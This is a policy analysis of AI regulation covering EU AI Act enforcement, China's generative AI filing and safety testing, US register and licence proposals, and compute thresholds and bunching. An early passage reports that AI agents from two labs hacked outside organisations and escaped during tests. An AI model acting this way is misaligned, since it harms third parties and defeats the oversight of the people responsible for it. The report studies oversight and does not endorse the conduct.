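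The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October, but it is unclear whether they belonged to the August round.

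As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information but had not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote that proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the incidents because the agents escaped during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The argument that all versions of a model are one model might help the Commission, but only if the agents ran on versions of models that the companies had already released in Europe.

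Whichever side wins, these cases will provide little evidence about whether notification helps the Commission find developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already well known. But a decision that testing falls outside the Act would weaken the notice, because a developer could more easily claim that an unreleased model was still under research.

### High-risk systems and the exemption that providers grant themselves

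The Act has separate rules for AI systems (finished products, such as a program that ranks job applicants) and the models inside them. "High-risk" systems include those whose uses are listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. They also include AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and check that the system meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment). Article 49 requires the provider of a listed system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Registrations of policing and border control systems go into a section of the database closed to the public, while those of critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

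None of the other duties depends on registration. A company that sells a high-risk recruitment program without registering it has broken the registration rule, and it must still meet the requirements for risk management and human oversight.

Article 6(3), however, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must document its reasons and, under Article 49, still enter the system in the database. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

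Suppose two companies sell software to recruiters. One company's program converts CVs into a standard format, which is plausibly a narrow procedural task. The other company's program scores applicants on their likely performance, and the company claims that the scores are only preparatory. Such scoring is probably profiling, so that claim looks wrong. An official who saw the program's entry in the database could ask for the company's reasoning, but without the entry the official would first have to discover the program some other way.

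In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the registration rule for exempted systems, as part of a package of amendments called the AI omnibus. It said this would reduce the registration burden for systems that perform tasks in high-risk areas but are not high-risk themselves. A reasonable argument for the change is that it would spare companies with harmless products the paperwork, while authorities could still demand their written assessments. The EU had already dropped a general duty to notify authorities in data protection.

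The argument for keeping the rule is that providers judge for themselves whether they are exempt, and they gain a great deal if they decide they are. If no entry were required, a company that wrongly claimed the exemption would avoid both the safety duties and the public record of its claim. An authority's right to demand the written assessment is of little use if it doesn't know the product exists. The entry also lets competitors, journalists and rejected applicants question a claim that an authority has missed.

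The amending law of 2026 kept the registration rule and simplified what providers have to enter. That seems sensible, because most of the benefit comes from knowing who the provider is, what the product does and why the provider thinks it is exempt. The rule still catches only providers that admit their product is listed in Annex III. A provider that decides its product falls outside the annex will not register it, even if that reading is wrong.

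The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the Commission had proposed a delay of up to a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The database therefore probably won't give a useful picture of how many companies claim the exemption until 2028.

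## Filing and licensing as a condition of release

Neither New York nor the European Union requires an official to approve a model before its release, but China comes much closer. Officials there test a public chatbot before giving its provider a filing number, and they can withhold the number if the chatbot fails. The procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, but for a company launching a product it works much like a licence.

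In the United States, researchers have proposed registers and licences for advanced models since 2023, and some members of Congress want to make release depend on government testing or approval.

### Who has to file in China

China's main rules are in the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures in English. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

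The Measures have no compute threshold. They can apply to a modest chatbot offered to the public but not to a far more powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff. The developer in the earlier example would have nothing to file during its 57-day training run, and would need to file only if it decided to offer the model to the Chinese public.

Even then, Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase the Measures do not define. The requirement would presumably cover a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people but not a tool that only tidies spreadsheets. An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

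Most of a provider's other duties are automatic. Whether or not it has filed, it must label generated images and video, handle complaints, and remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. Like New York, China combines automatic duties with a filing requirement, but Chinese officials examine the product as well as the paperwork.

### Two kinds of filing

The older procedure is algorithm filing. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023), it covers five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, recommend it to individual users, rank it, search or filter it, or make scheduling decisions. Companies that supply generative technology to others also have to file. A company files within 10 working days of launching its service, according to *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a summary of the rules by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. The regulator then has 30 working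 days to issue a number or reject the filing with reasons.

Generative services under Article 17 also go through a heavier procedure, usually called large-model filing. The need to complete it before launch seems to come more from how the authorities run the procedure than from the text of the Measures. Article 17 sets no date and refers companies to the algorithm rules, whose deadline falls after launch. But officials call the main document a "launch filing form" and test the service through accounts the company sets up for them.

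### What officials receive and test

A city government's guide for companies, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes large-model filing step by step. The company gets the form from the internet regulator's provincial office and assesses its own service. It then submits a safety assessment report along with:

- a description of the model, how it works and its training data;
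- its user agreement, privacy policy and rules for labelling data;
- the keywords it blocks and its test questions; and
- test accounts, some with the company's extra content filters switched on and some without.

The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model itself produces.

Provincial officials check the documents and test the service. If it fails, the company has to revise the documents or change what the model can do, following the officials' comments, and resubmit. If it passes, the provincial office sends it to the national regulator, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. The service then either receives a number or, if it fails, has to start the launch filing again.

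Apps that call a model someone else has already filed go through a shorter procedure, which Chinese officials call registration. Local offices handle it, and the app's developer does not have to submit a safety assessment report. A start-up that builds a travel assistant on a large company's chatbot would probably use this procedure.

The tests follow a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

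A separate test measures refusals. Testers ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. With 300 of each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. The second group must cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

A model close to the pass mark could pass by luck. If 11% of a model's answers contained a listed risk, the model would still pass a random test of 1,000 questions about 17% of the time. If officials let the company submit the unchanged model four times, the chance of passing at least once would be slightly better than even.

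The standard is not compulsory. Jia's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* made the same point about a 2024 predecessor, whose effect depended on how regulators, developers and outside evaluators chose to use it. But the standard's introduction gives filing as one of its purposes, so a company that ignores the standard risks failing the review. CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter requirements on an industry that is so competitive and updates its models so quickly.

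Nearly all of the 31 risks concern forbidden or harmful content. The list does not mention models escaping human control or helping to build weapons, although a general category for illegal content might cover help with weapons. China has shown that a government can review large numbers of generative AI products before release, but it has provided much less evidence that officials can test for the catastrophic risks that the American laws address.

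### The filing number and the official count

The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Completed filings therefore rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

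An app that is already online must show which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and number, in a prominent place or on its product page. Anyone can check the number against the regulator's published list. But a dishonest company could copy a real number while running a different model, and users would find this hard to detect.

The notice records only one change to an existing filing in September and October. That is surprisingly few for more than a thousand services, since companies update their models often. Either most updates do not count as changes that a company has to file, or many companies are not filing them. Under the national standard, providers should have a procedure for reassessing a model internally after an important update, so the official review may mostly concern the version that a company first launches. But extending a service to new devices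 can count as a change. Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a November headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Services that have not filed

The regulator's count leaves out services that should have filed but did not, and nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of their number. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, and failure to file or register was one of its first targets. Officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua.

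That is more than six times the number of services and apps on the official list. But the 14,000 figure covers several kinds of violation, including weak content filters and missing labels, not just failure to file.

The second phase focused on harmful content. Providers that refused to fix such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The Interim Measures also let the authorities order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can tell other bodies to take technical measures against it, presumably by blocking it.

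### Where filing works as a licence

The Interim Measures do not call the filing a licence, and Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain a licence where another law calls for one. In practice, though, the provider of a public chatbot has to satisfy two levels of officials about how its model behaves before it gets a filing number. Under simple registration, officials would have to accept a complete and accurate form even if the model performed badly.

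The description fits China's other procedures less well. Algorithm filing comes after launch, so it is closer to an ordinary registration duty with a later check. An app built on a filed model relies largely on the review the model has already passed.

It is hard to tell how strict the large-model review is, because the regulator's notice gives the number of completed filings but not the number of refusals or of companies that changed their models to pass. Even if officials almost never refuse a filing, the review may still have a large effect, because companies would adjust their models before applying.

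### Proposals for registers and licences

American proposals for a register would leave officials much less discretion. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, called for a confidential government register of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

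Under the proposal, registration would bring no other requirements at first, and licensing would come later, but the register would still have some of a licence's force. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would, at a minimum, lose its registration and could not then lawfully deploy the model. Officials could therefore block a release because of a false filing, but they could not block a dangerous model that the developer had described honestly.

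McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out a more detailed version. Developers would mostly report information they already had, such as training compute, hardware, security measures and any test results, and would confirm or update it twice a year. The government would fine a developer a percentage of its annual turnover for failing to comply, and customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. The proposal rules out licensing and mandatory standards, and a developer that had done no safety testing could apparently still register if it reported that.

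Anderljung and colleagues were more open to licences and suggested that governments might require them for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them too. Most AI companies would not need a licence, because the proposal concerns only models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They warned against regulating too much and against moving too slowly.

It is hard to choose between licensing deployment and licensing development. If a developer needs permission only to deploy a model, someone could steal the model, or the developer could lose control of it, before the developer applies for a licence. If the developer needs permission to train, officials have to decide before there is a finished model to test, so they would have to rely on the developer's plans, its security and its record with earlier models.

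Three bills in Congress differ from one another in much the same way as the register and licensing proposals do. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, model weights and other material on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not require the model to pass the tests, so a developer could apparently cooperate fully, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway.

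Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require only a filing. Neither bill has become law.

For now, the US government gets early access to AI models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release, and a further agreement followed in September 2026.

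### What a licence adds to a register

American drug regulation shows that the effect of a filing requirement depends heavily on what happens when officials do nothing. Under a 1938 law, a company had to file an application before selling a new drug, but it could normally start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected. Since 1962, the burden has been on the company, which must supply evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

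A licence for AI models would shift the burden of proof in the same way. Suppose a developer's tests cannot show whether its new model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The laws in California and New York would let the developer release the model if it published the required documents and its own safety framework allowed the release. A licensing authority could refuse a licence until the developer had better evidence. The authority would also get answers faster, because the developer could not release the model without replying.

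In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires experiments and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. China's large-model filing roughly fits that definition. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. Every packet of a drug contains the same molecule, whereas a developer keeps updating a model and its customers adapt it and connect it to other software. The single change in China's notice for September and October suggests that this problem is real.

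Carpenter and Ezell also point out that regulators face deeper uncertainty about the possible harms of AI than about those of drugs. Researchers in a drug trial can count deaths and side effects among patients, but nobody can list in advance everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. Harm may also spread well beyond the user. Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and deploying a system, so it may be unclear which should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, and they think that better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

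Guha, Lawrence and colleagues are more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warn that a rule can miss the harm that prompted it, and that agencies may lack the expertise to run these schemes. They would start with the reporting of harmful incidents, so that the government understands the risks better before choosing a stricter measure. This seems a good way to learn about common harms, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that might happen only once, because the first useful report would come too late.

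### Tests, delay, influence and barriers to entry

A licensing authority needs a test that separates acceptable models from dangerous ones. China can set a numerical pass mark because a tester can read an answer and decide whether it contains forbidden content. Rare dangers are harder to measure. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's true rate of dangerous answers to such questions is below about 0.3%. A million similar questions could still produce up to about 3,000 dangerous answers.

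Supporters of licensing can reply that poor tests are a reason to withhold permission, and that companies would invest more in testing if they needed permission to launch. This argument is reasonable for a few models that might cause mass casualties. But if no developer could meet the standard, the licensing requirement would amount to a ban, and a legislature that wanted a ban should vote for one openly.

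Review also takes time. Beijing officials said in February that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is about as long as the example developer's training run. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a two-month review would take up a third of each model's time as the company's leading product. If updates also needed approval, a fix for a safety problem might have to wait for review too.

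An authority could reduce the delay by letting urgent fixes go ahead and by giving products built on an approved model a lighter procedure, as China does. It could also work to a fixed deadline, but if products were approved automatically when the deadline passed, a slow official could let a bad product through, as could happen under the 1938 drug law.

Companies may also gain too much influence over the rules. The bodies that drafted China's standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, all of which offer AI models. There is good reason to involve these companies, since they know the technology better than most officials, and universities and government testing bodies also took part. Companies can influence automatic duties too, as California's changes to SB 53 after industry opposition showed. But licensing lets them press officials over each application as well as over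 the general rules. Publishing refusals, with reasons, would make favouritism easier to detect.

Licensing can also keep new companies out. A provider that follows the Chinese standard needs thousands of test questions and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it should update every week. The 1,245 completed filings suggest that the system has not limited the market to a few very large companies, but they do not show how many small companies gave up. The lighter route for apps helps small companies but makes them dependent on the larger companies whose models they use.

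This cost matters less for frontier models, because a company that can run 50,000 advanced chips for two months can afford to prepare an application. The risk to competition would grow if cheaper computing brought smaller developers over a fixed threshold, or if officials used the licence to protect established companies from new rivals.

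## Thresholds: how coverage is measured and how firms respond

Licences, registers and automatic duties all need a threshold, and usually only the developer can measure whether a model crosses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the compute thresholds governments have adopted rely on developers' self-reported figures.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate a model's training compute. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, the research group Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. If the estimate is 8 × 10^25, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, so the estimate can't settle whether the model has passed the American threshold of 10^26.

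### What the statutes count

California and New York add up the computing a developer uses for a model's original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A law that counted only the original run would miss a growing share of the computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that these later stages had once taken about 1% of training compute, and that industry observers by then put them at 10% to 20%. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and the later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.13 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold.

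How to count operations is less clear when a model branches. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, then makes three specialised versions of it, each with a further 10^25. Each version took 9 × 10^25 operations, but the family took 1.1 × 10^26. Counting each version separately seems the better reading, because the statutes define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, and no single version used the family's total.

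A company that adapts someone else's model seems to fall outside both laws unless it does an enormous amount of training itself. The California Legislature defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, so another company's operations should not count. SB 1047, California's vetoed predecessor to SB 53, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

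Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and whether a developer should count the same stretch of training twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If models start to learn continuously after release, all the computing used to run them might count as training. Two states could answer these questions differently, so a model might be a frontier model in one but not the other, even though both set the threshold at 10^26.

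Money is easier to count than computing operations, though laws differ on the period they count it over. California and New York use the preceding calendar year, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act uses the previous 36 months and repeats the test on the first day of every month. A company that spent $400 million a year would pass the bill's $1 billion spending threshold within three years. The longer period also makes one weak year less likely to release a company from its duties.

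The bill counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training, however the company treats the money in its accounts or tax returns. This makes it harder to avoid the threshold by relabelling costs, but a company just under the threshold would also move closer to it by paying for more safety tests. That is probably a minor problem when the threshold is $1 billion.

Both approaches leave out a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. It could spend $5 billion on training and still not count as a "large" developer, because California, New York and the federal bill all require a minimum revenue.

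### Model, company or capability

Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and a developer can calculate it before training ends. They also thought outsiders could verify it. They considered it an imperfect measure of risk, so they recommended it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

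The correlation weakened soon afterwards. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more time to reason. This reasoning uses computing power after training, and a training threshold does not count it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

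They propose regulating companies instead. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models do, so the threshold would need fewer updates. Rules for companies can also deal with dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a rival state that steals a valuable algorithm.

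The main weakness of company-based rules is that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such rules might then be inadequate. California's legislators also wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose serious risks and require further legislation.

A threshold based on capability could discourage developers from testing their models, even though it seems to address the danger most directly. If a developer came under the law only once it knew that its model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, it would have a reason not to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive "perverse", especially as the public gets most of its knowledge of these risks from developers. The EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" could have the same effect, although its compute presumption settles most cases.

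The American laws combine the approaches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. This protects start-ups, but it also lets a developer avoid most of the duties by staying below either threshold.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends the opposite, a cost threshold and a compute threshold that each trigger duties independently. Human-written text is expensive but uses no computing power, while machine-generated text is cheap but uses a great deal. A developer could keep one figure low by changing its mix of data, but keeping both low would be harder. Each figure can also be used to check the other. A developer that buys services from an outside supplier may not know how much computing they used, but it will have an invoice. An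 either-or test would cover more companies that pose little risk, so it is better suited to a light duty such as notification than to an annual audit.

### Drafting against avoidance

Cumulative counting stops a developer from avoiding the law by dividing its training into stages, and affiliate rules stop it from doing so by splitting into subsidiaries. California and New York count every business under direct or indirect common control. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that would leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress could easily correct the wording first.

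Ball and Ramakrishnan do not think that corporate splitting is a serious threat. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, splitting one up would be obvious. The New York State Legislature added another protection by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This would give New York a clear basis for adding together the computing of two separate companies that shared a training run. SB 53's definitions do not contain that phrase.

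The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The new model may need far less compute. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour per chip and the chip speed from the earlier example, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the ordinary threshold.

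The distillation clause covered more models but few new companies, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A company that had only spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would not have qualified. The 2026 amendment removed the clause, so a frontier developer in New York can now release a small distilled model without publishing a transparency report on it.

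A weakness of the same text was that cheaper computing could release a developer from the law without any change in its model. The text covered an ordinary frontier model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. That cost included only the final training run, at average cloud prices when training began. The example developer's run takes about 67 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it would cost about $135 million, so the law would cover the model, but at $1.40 it would cost about $94 million and fall below the threshold.

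Official designation can cover models that a law's written thresholds miss. The European Commission can designate a model even if it is below 10^25 FLOP, but California and New York give officials no such power over individual models.

They also leave changes to the threshold to the legislature. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers responded to opposition by replacing that power with an annual report that only makes recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds, after a review at least every two years, but not lower them. Allowing only increases makes sense if the concern is that ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would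 have to lower the threshold itself.

Updating thresholds frequently may not end avoidance either. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) hypothesizes that when regulators move a threshold because firms cluster just below it, some firms will try to stay just below the new one.

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 contains 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations, and it identifies 22 more that may exceed that level. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26), had numerical estimates above 10^26.

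Both totals should now be much higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection leaves out models that developers never reveal. It also counts a base model and the versions trained from it as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

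### How researchers detect bunching

If firms avoid a threshold, an unusual number of them should appear just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they need to know how many firms would have been there without the threshold.

They usually sort firms into narrow bands, for example by turnover, and count the firms in each band. They then set aside the bands near the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the others:

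E(z) = b₀ + b₁z + b₂z² + … + bₖzᵏ

Here E(z) is the expected number of firms in a band at distance z from the threshold, and the researchers choose the values of b that best fit the bands farther away. They extend the curve across the gap and compare it with the actual count:

excess = (actual − expected) ÷ expected

If the curve predicts 100 firms just below the threshold and there are 140, the excess is 40%. There should also be a shortage just above the threshold, where the extra firms would otherwise have been.

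The method works only if nothing else causes a cluster at that point. People like round numbers, so a cluster of deals priced just below $50 million might have little to do with a legal threshold there. If the law changes the threshold and the cluster moves with it, avoidance becomes a much better explanation.

### Evidence from tax, securities and merger law

A British business must register for value added tax (VAT) once its annual turnover passes £90,000, the threshold since 2024. Crossing it can be expensive. Suppose a hairdresser takes £90,000 a year and cannot raise her prices. If she takes slightly more and has to register, a sixth of her takings goes to the tax authority, less any VAT she can reclaim on purchases. If she reclaims nothing, she would need to take £108,000 to be as well off as she was at £90,000.

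Liu, Lockwood, Almunia and Tam (2021) used tax records to study this VAT threshold in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. They found a cluster of businesses just below it, but almost half of the businesses below the threshold had registered voluntarily. Businesses that spent more on supplies were less likely to cluster there and more likely to register voluntarily, and registration lets them reclaim more tax on what they buy. The same pattern held for businesses that sold more to other companies, which can usually reclaim the VAT they are charged.

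Many businesses register for VAT voluntarily, so firms seem to be avoiding the tax when it would cost them money, rather than registration itself. A business that should have registered owes VAT from the date it should have done so, even if it stays off the register.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report on their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this duty for companies whose shares held by outside investors were worth less than $75 million. Those companies were already registered with the Commission and filing annual reports, so crossing the threshold automatically added a duty without requiring a new registration.

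In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) compared exempt companies with control groups. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would tend to hold down the share price. The study examines how companies stayed small rather than estimating how many clustered below the threshold. It suggests that a threshold can change business decisions as well as what companies report.

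In the United States, companies planning a merger worth more than a set threshold must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to assign a lower price.

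The study also offers some evidence that the missing notifications mattered. After such deals, the share values, profit margins and product prices of the buyers and their competitors rose, as one would expect if some of the mergers had weakened competition. The general ban on anticompetitive mergers covers small deals too, but the authorities were no longer automatically notified of them.

### What carries over to AI

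There are too few frontier models to run a convincing version of the merger study on them. Epoch AI's list has about 30 models between 10^25 and 10^26. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about three would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. A 40% excess would add roughly one model, but with an average of three, chance alone would produce four or more about a third of the time. Errors in outside estimates would make an excess even harder to detect.

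The list shows no cluster below the American line. No model with a numerical estimate falls between GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4. But California did not enact its law until September 2025, so this gap is poor evidence of how developers respond to the law. The list also cannot be used to check for a cluster below the EU's line, because it includes only models thought to be above 10^25.

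A model may fall below a threshold for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last, a trend that would have required about 10^27 operations to pre-train GPT-5. OpenAI broke the trend after GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people. An investigator who saw only the compute figures could mistake such a decision for an attempt to stay under the threshold.

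Large jumps also mean that a developer must give up more to stay below a threshold. A shop that would otherwise take £92,000 can get under the VAT threshold by giving up about 2% of its sales, whereas a developer planning to use 5 × 10^26 operations would have to give up 80% of its computing to get under 10^26. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A company that stayed at the threshold for two years while its rivals kept up that pace would have a sixteenth of their compute. The leading companies therefore have little reason to bunch just below the threshold, particularly as most published safety frameworks before the law required it.

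The temptation is greater for a company slightly behind the leaders. The example developer, which plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26, could get under the American threshold by using a sixth less compute. It might well do so if it expected the duties to be costly and the loss in performance to be small. As more companies reach this scale, more of them will be in that position.

Developers may also adjust what they report without changing how they train. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* separates clustering in the figures that regulators see from clustering in what firms actually do. The difference matters in the EU because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations could report 9.5 × 10^24 and stay within that margin. Several such reports would look like clustering even if no developer had cut a training run short.

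### Registration or the sharp line

These studies suggest that firms bunch below a threshold mainly because it is sharp and crossing it triggers a costly duty, whether or not that duty involves registration. The securities case is the clearest evidence, since the companies were already registered. An automatic duty for AI developers that starts at exactly 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue gives companies near the threshold the same kind of incentive to stay below it.

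A compulsory filing strengthens a company's incentive to stay below the threshold only by as much as it adds to the cost of crossing it. New York's disclosure statement, even with the cost share, is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue, so it probably would not cause much more bunching below the threshold than California's law, which requires no such statement.

Making the safety duties depend on registration could reduce bunching, because a company that can escape those duties by failing to register has less need to keep its model below the threshold. A smooth distribution around the threshold might then mean that companies were crossing it without registering.

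Legislatures can discourage bunching by spreading duties over several thresholds, so that crossing any one of them adds less of a burden. The FRONTIER Act does this to some extent, because only developers in its largest tier need a licensed verification organisation. The EU applies both its light notice requirement and its heavier safety duties at 10^25. If it required notice at, say, 5 × 10^24, a developer that stopped just short of 10^25 would still have to tell the Commission about its model.

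## What an authority can check with and without a register

With a lower notification threshold, the European Commission would learn about more models, but it still wouldn't know whether the compute figures were accurate or whether some other developer had failed to notify it. An authority that supervises AI developers must answer four separate questions: which developers the law covers, whether each filed what it owed, whether the filings are true, and whether anything is missing.

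A developer's filings are correct if everything it declared is true, and complete if it declared everything it should have. Suppose a large developer in New York publishes an accurate release report on its chatbot. It also has a stronger model that only its own researchers use, and it leaves its assessment of that model's risks out of the summaries it sends to the state. Its filings are correct but incomplete, and an official could check the chatbot report thoroughly without discovering the omission.

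| Question | Automatic duty | Register | Licence | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Supplies a definition but no names | Names those that came forward | Names those that applied | Outside evidence of large training runs |
| Did each file what it owed? | Only for developers the authority already knows | Yes, for those on the list | Yes, for applicants | The date on which each duty fell due |
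| Is the filing true? | Not by itself | Not by itself | Partly, if officials test the model | Computer logs, inspections, independent tests |
| Was anything left out? | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Records that the developer does not control |

Licensing helps an authority most in detecting missing paperwork, but if developers need a licence only to release a model, the authority will receive no application for a model the company doesn't release.

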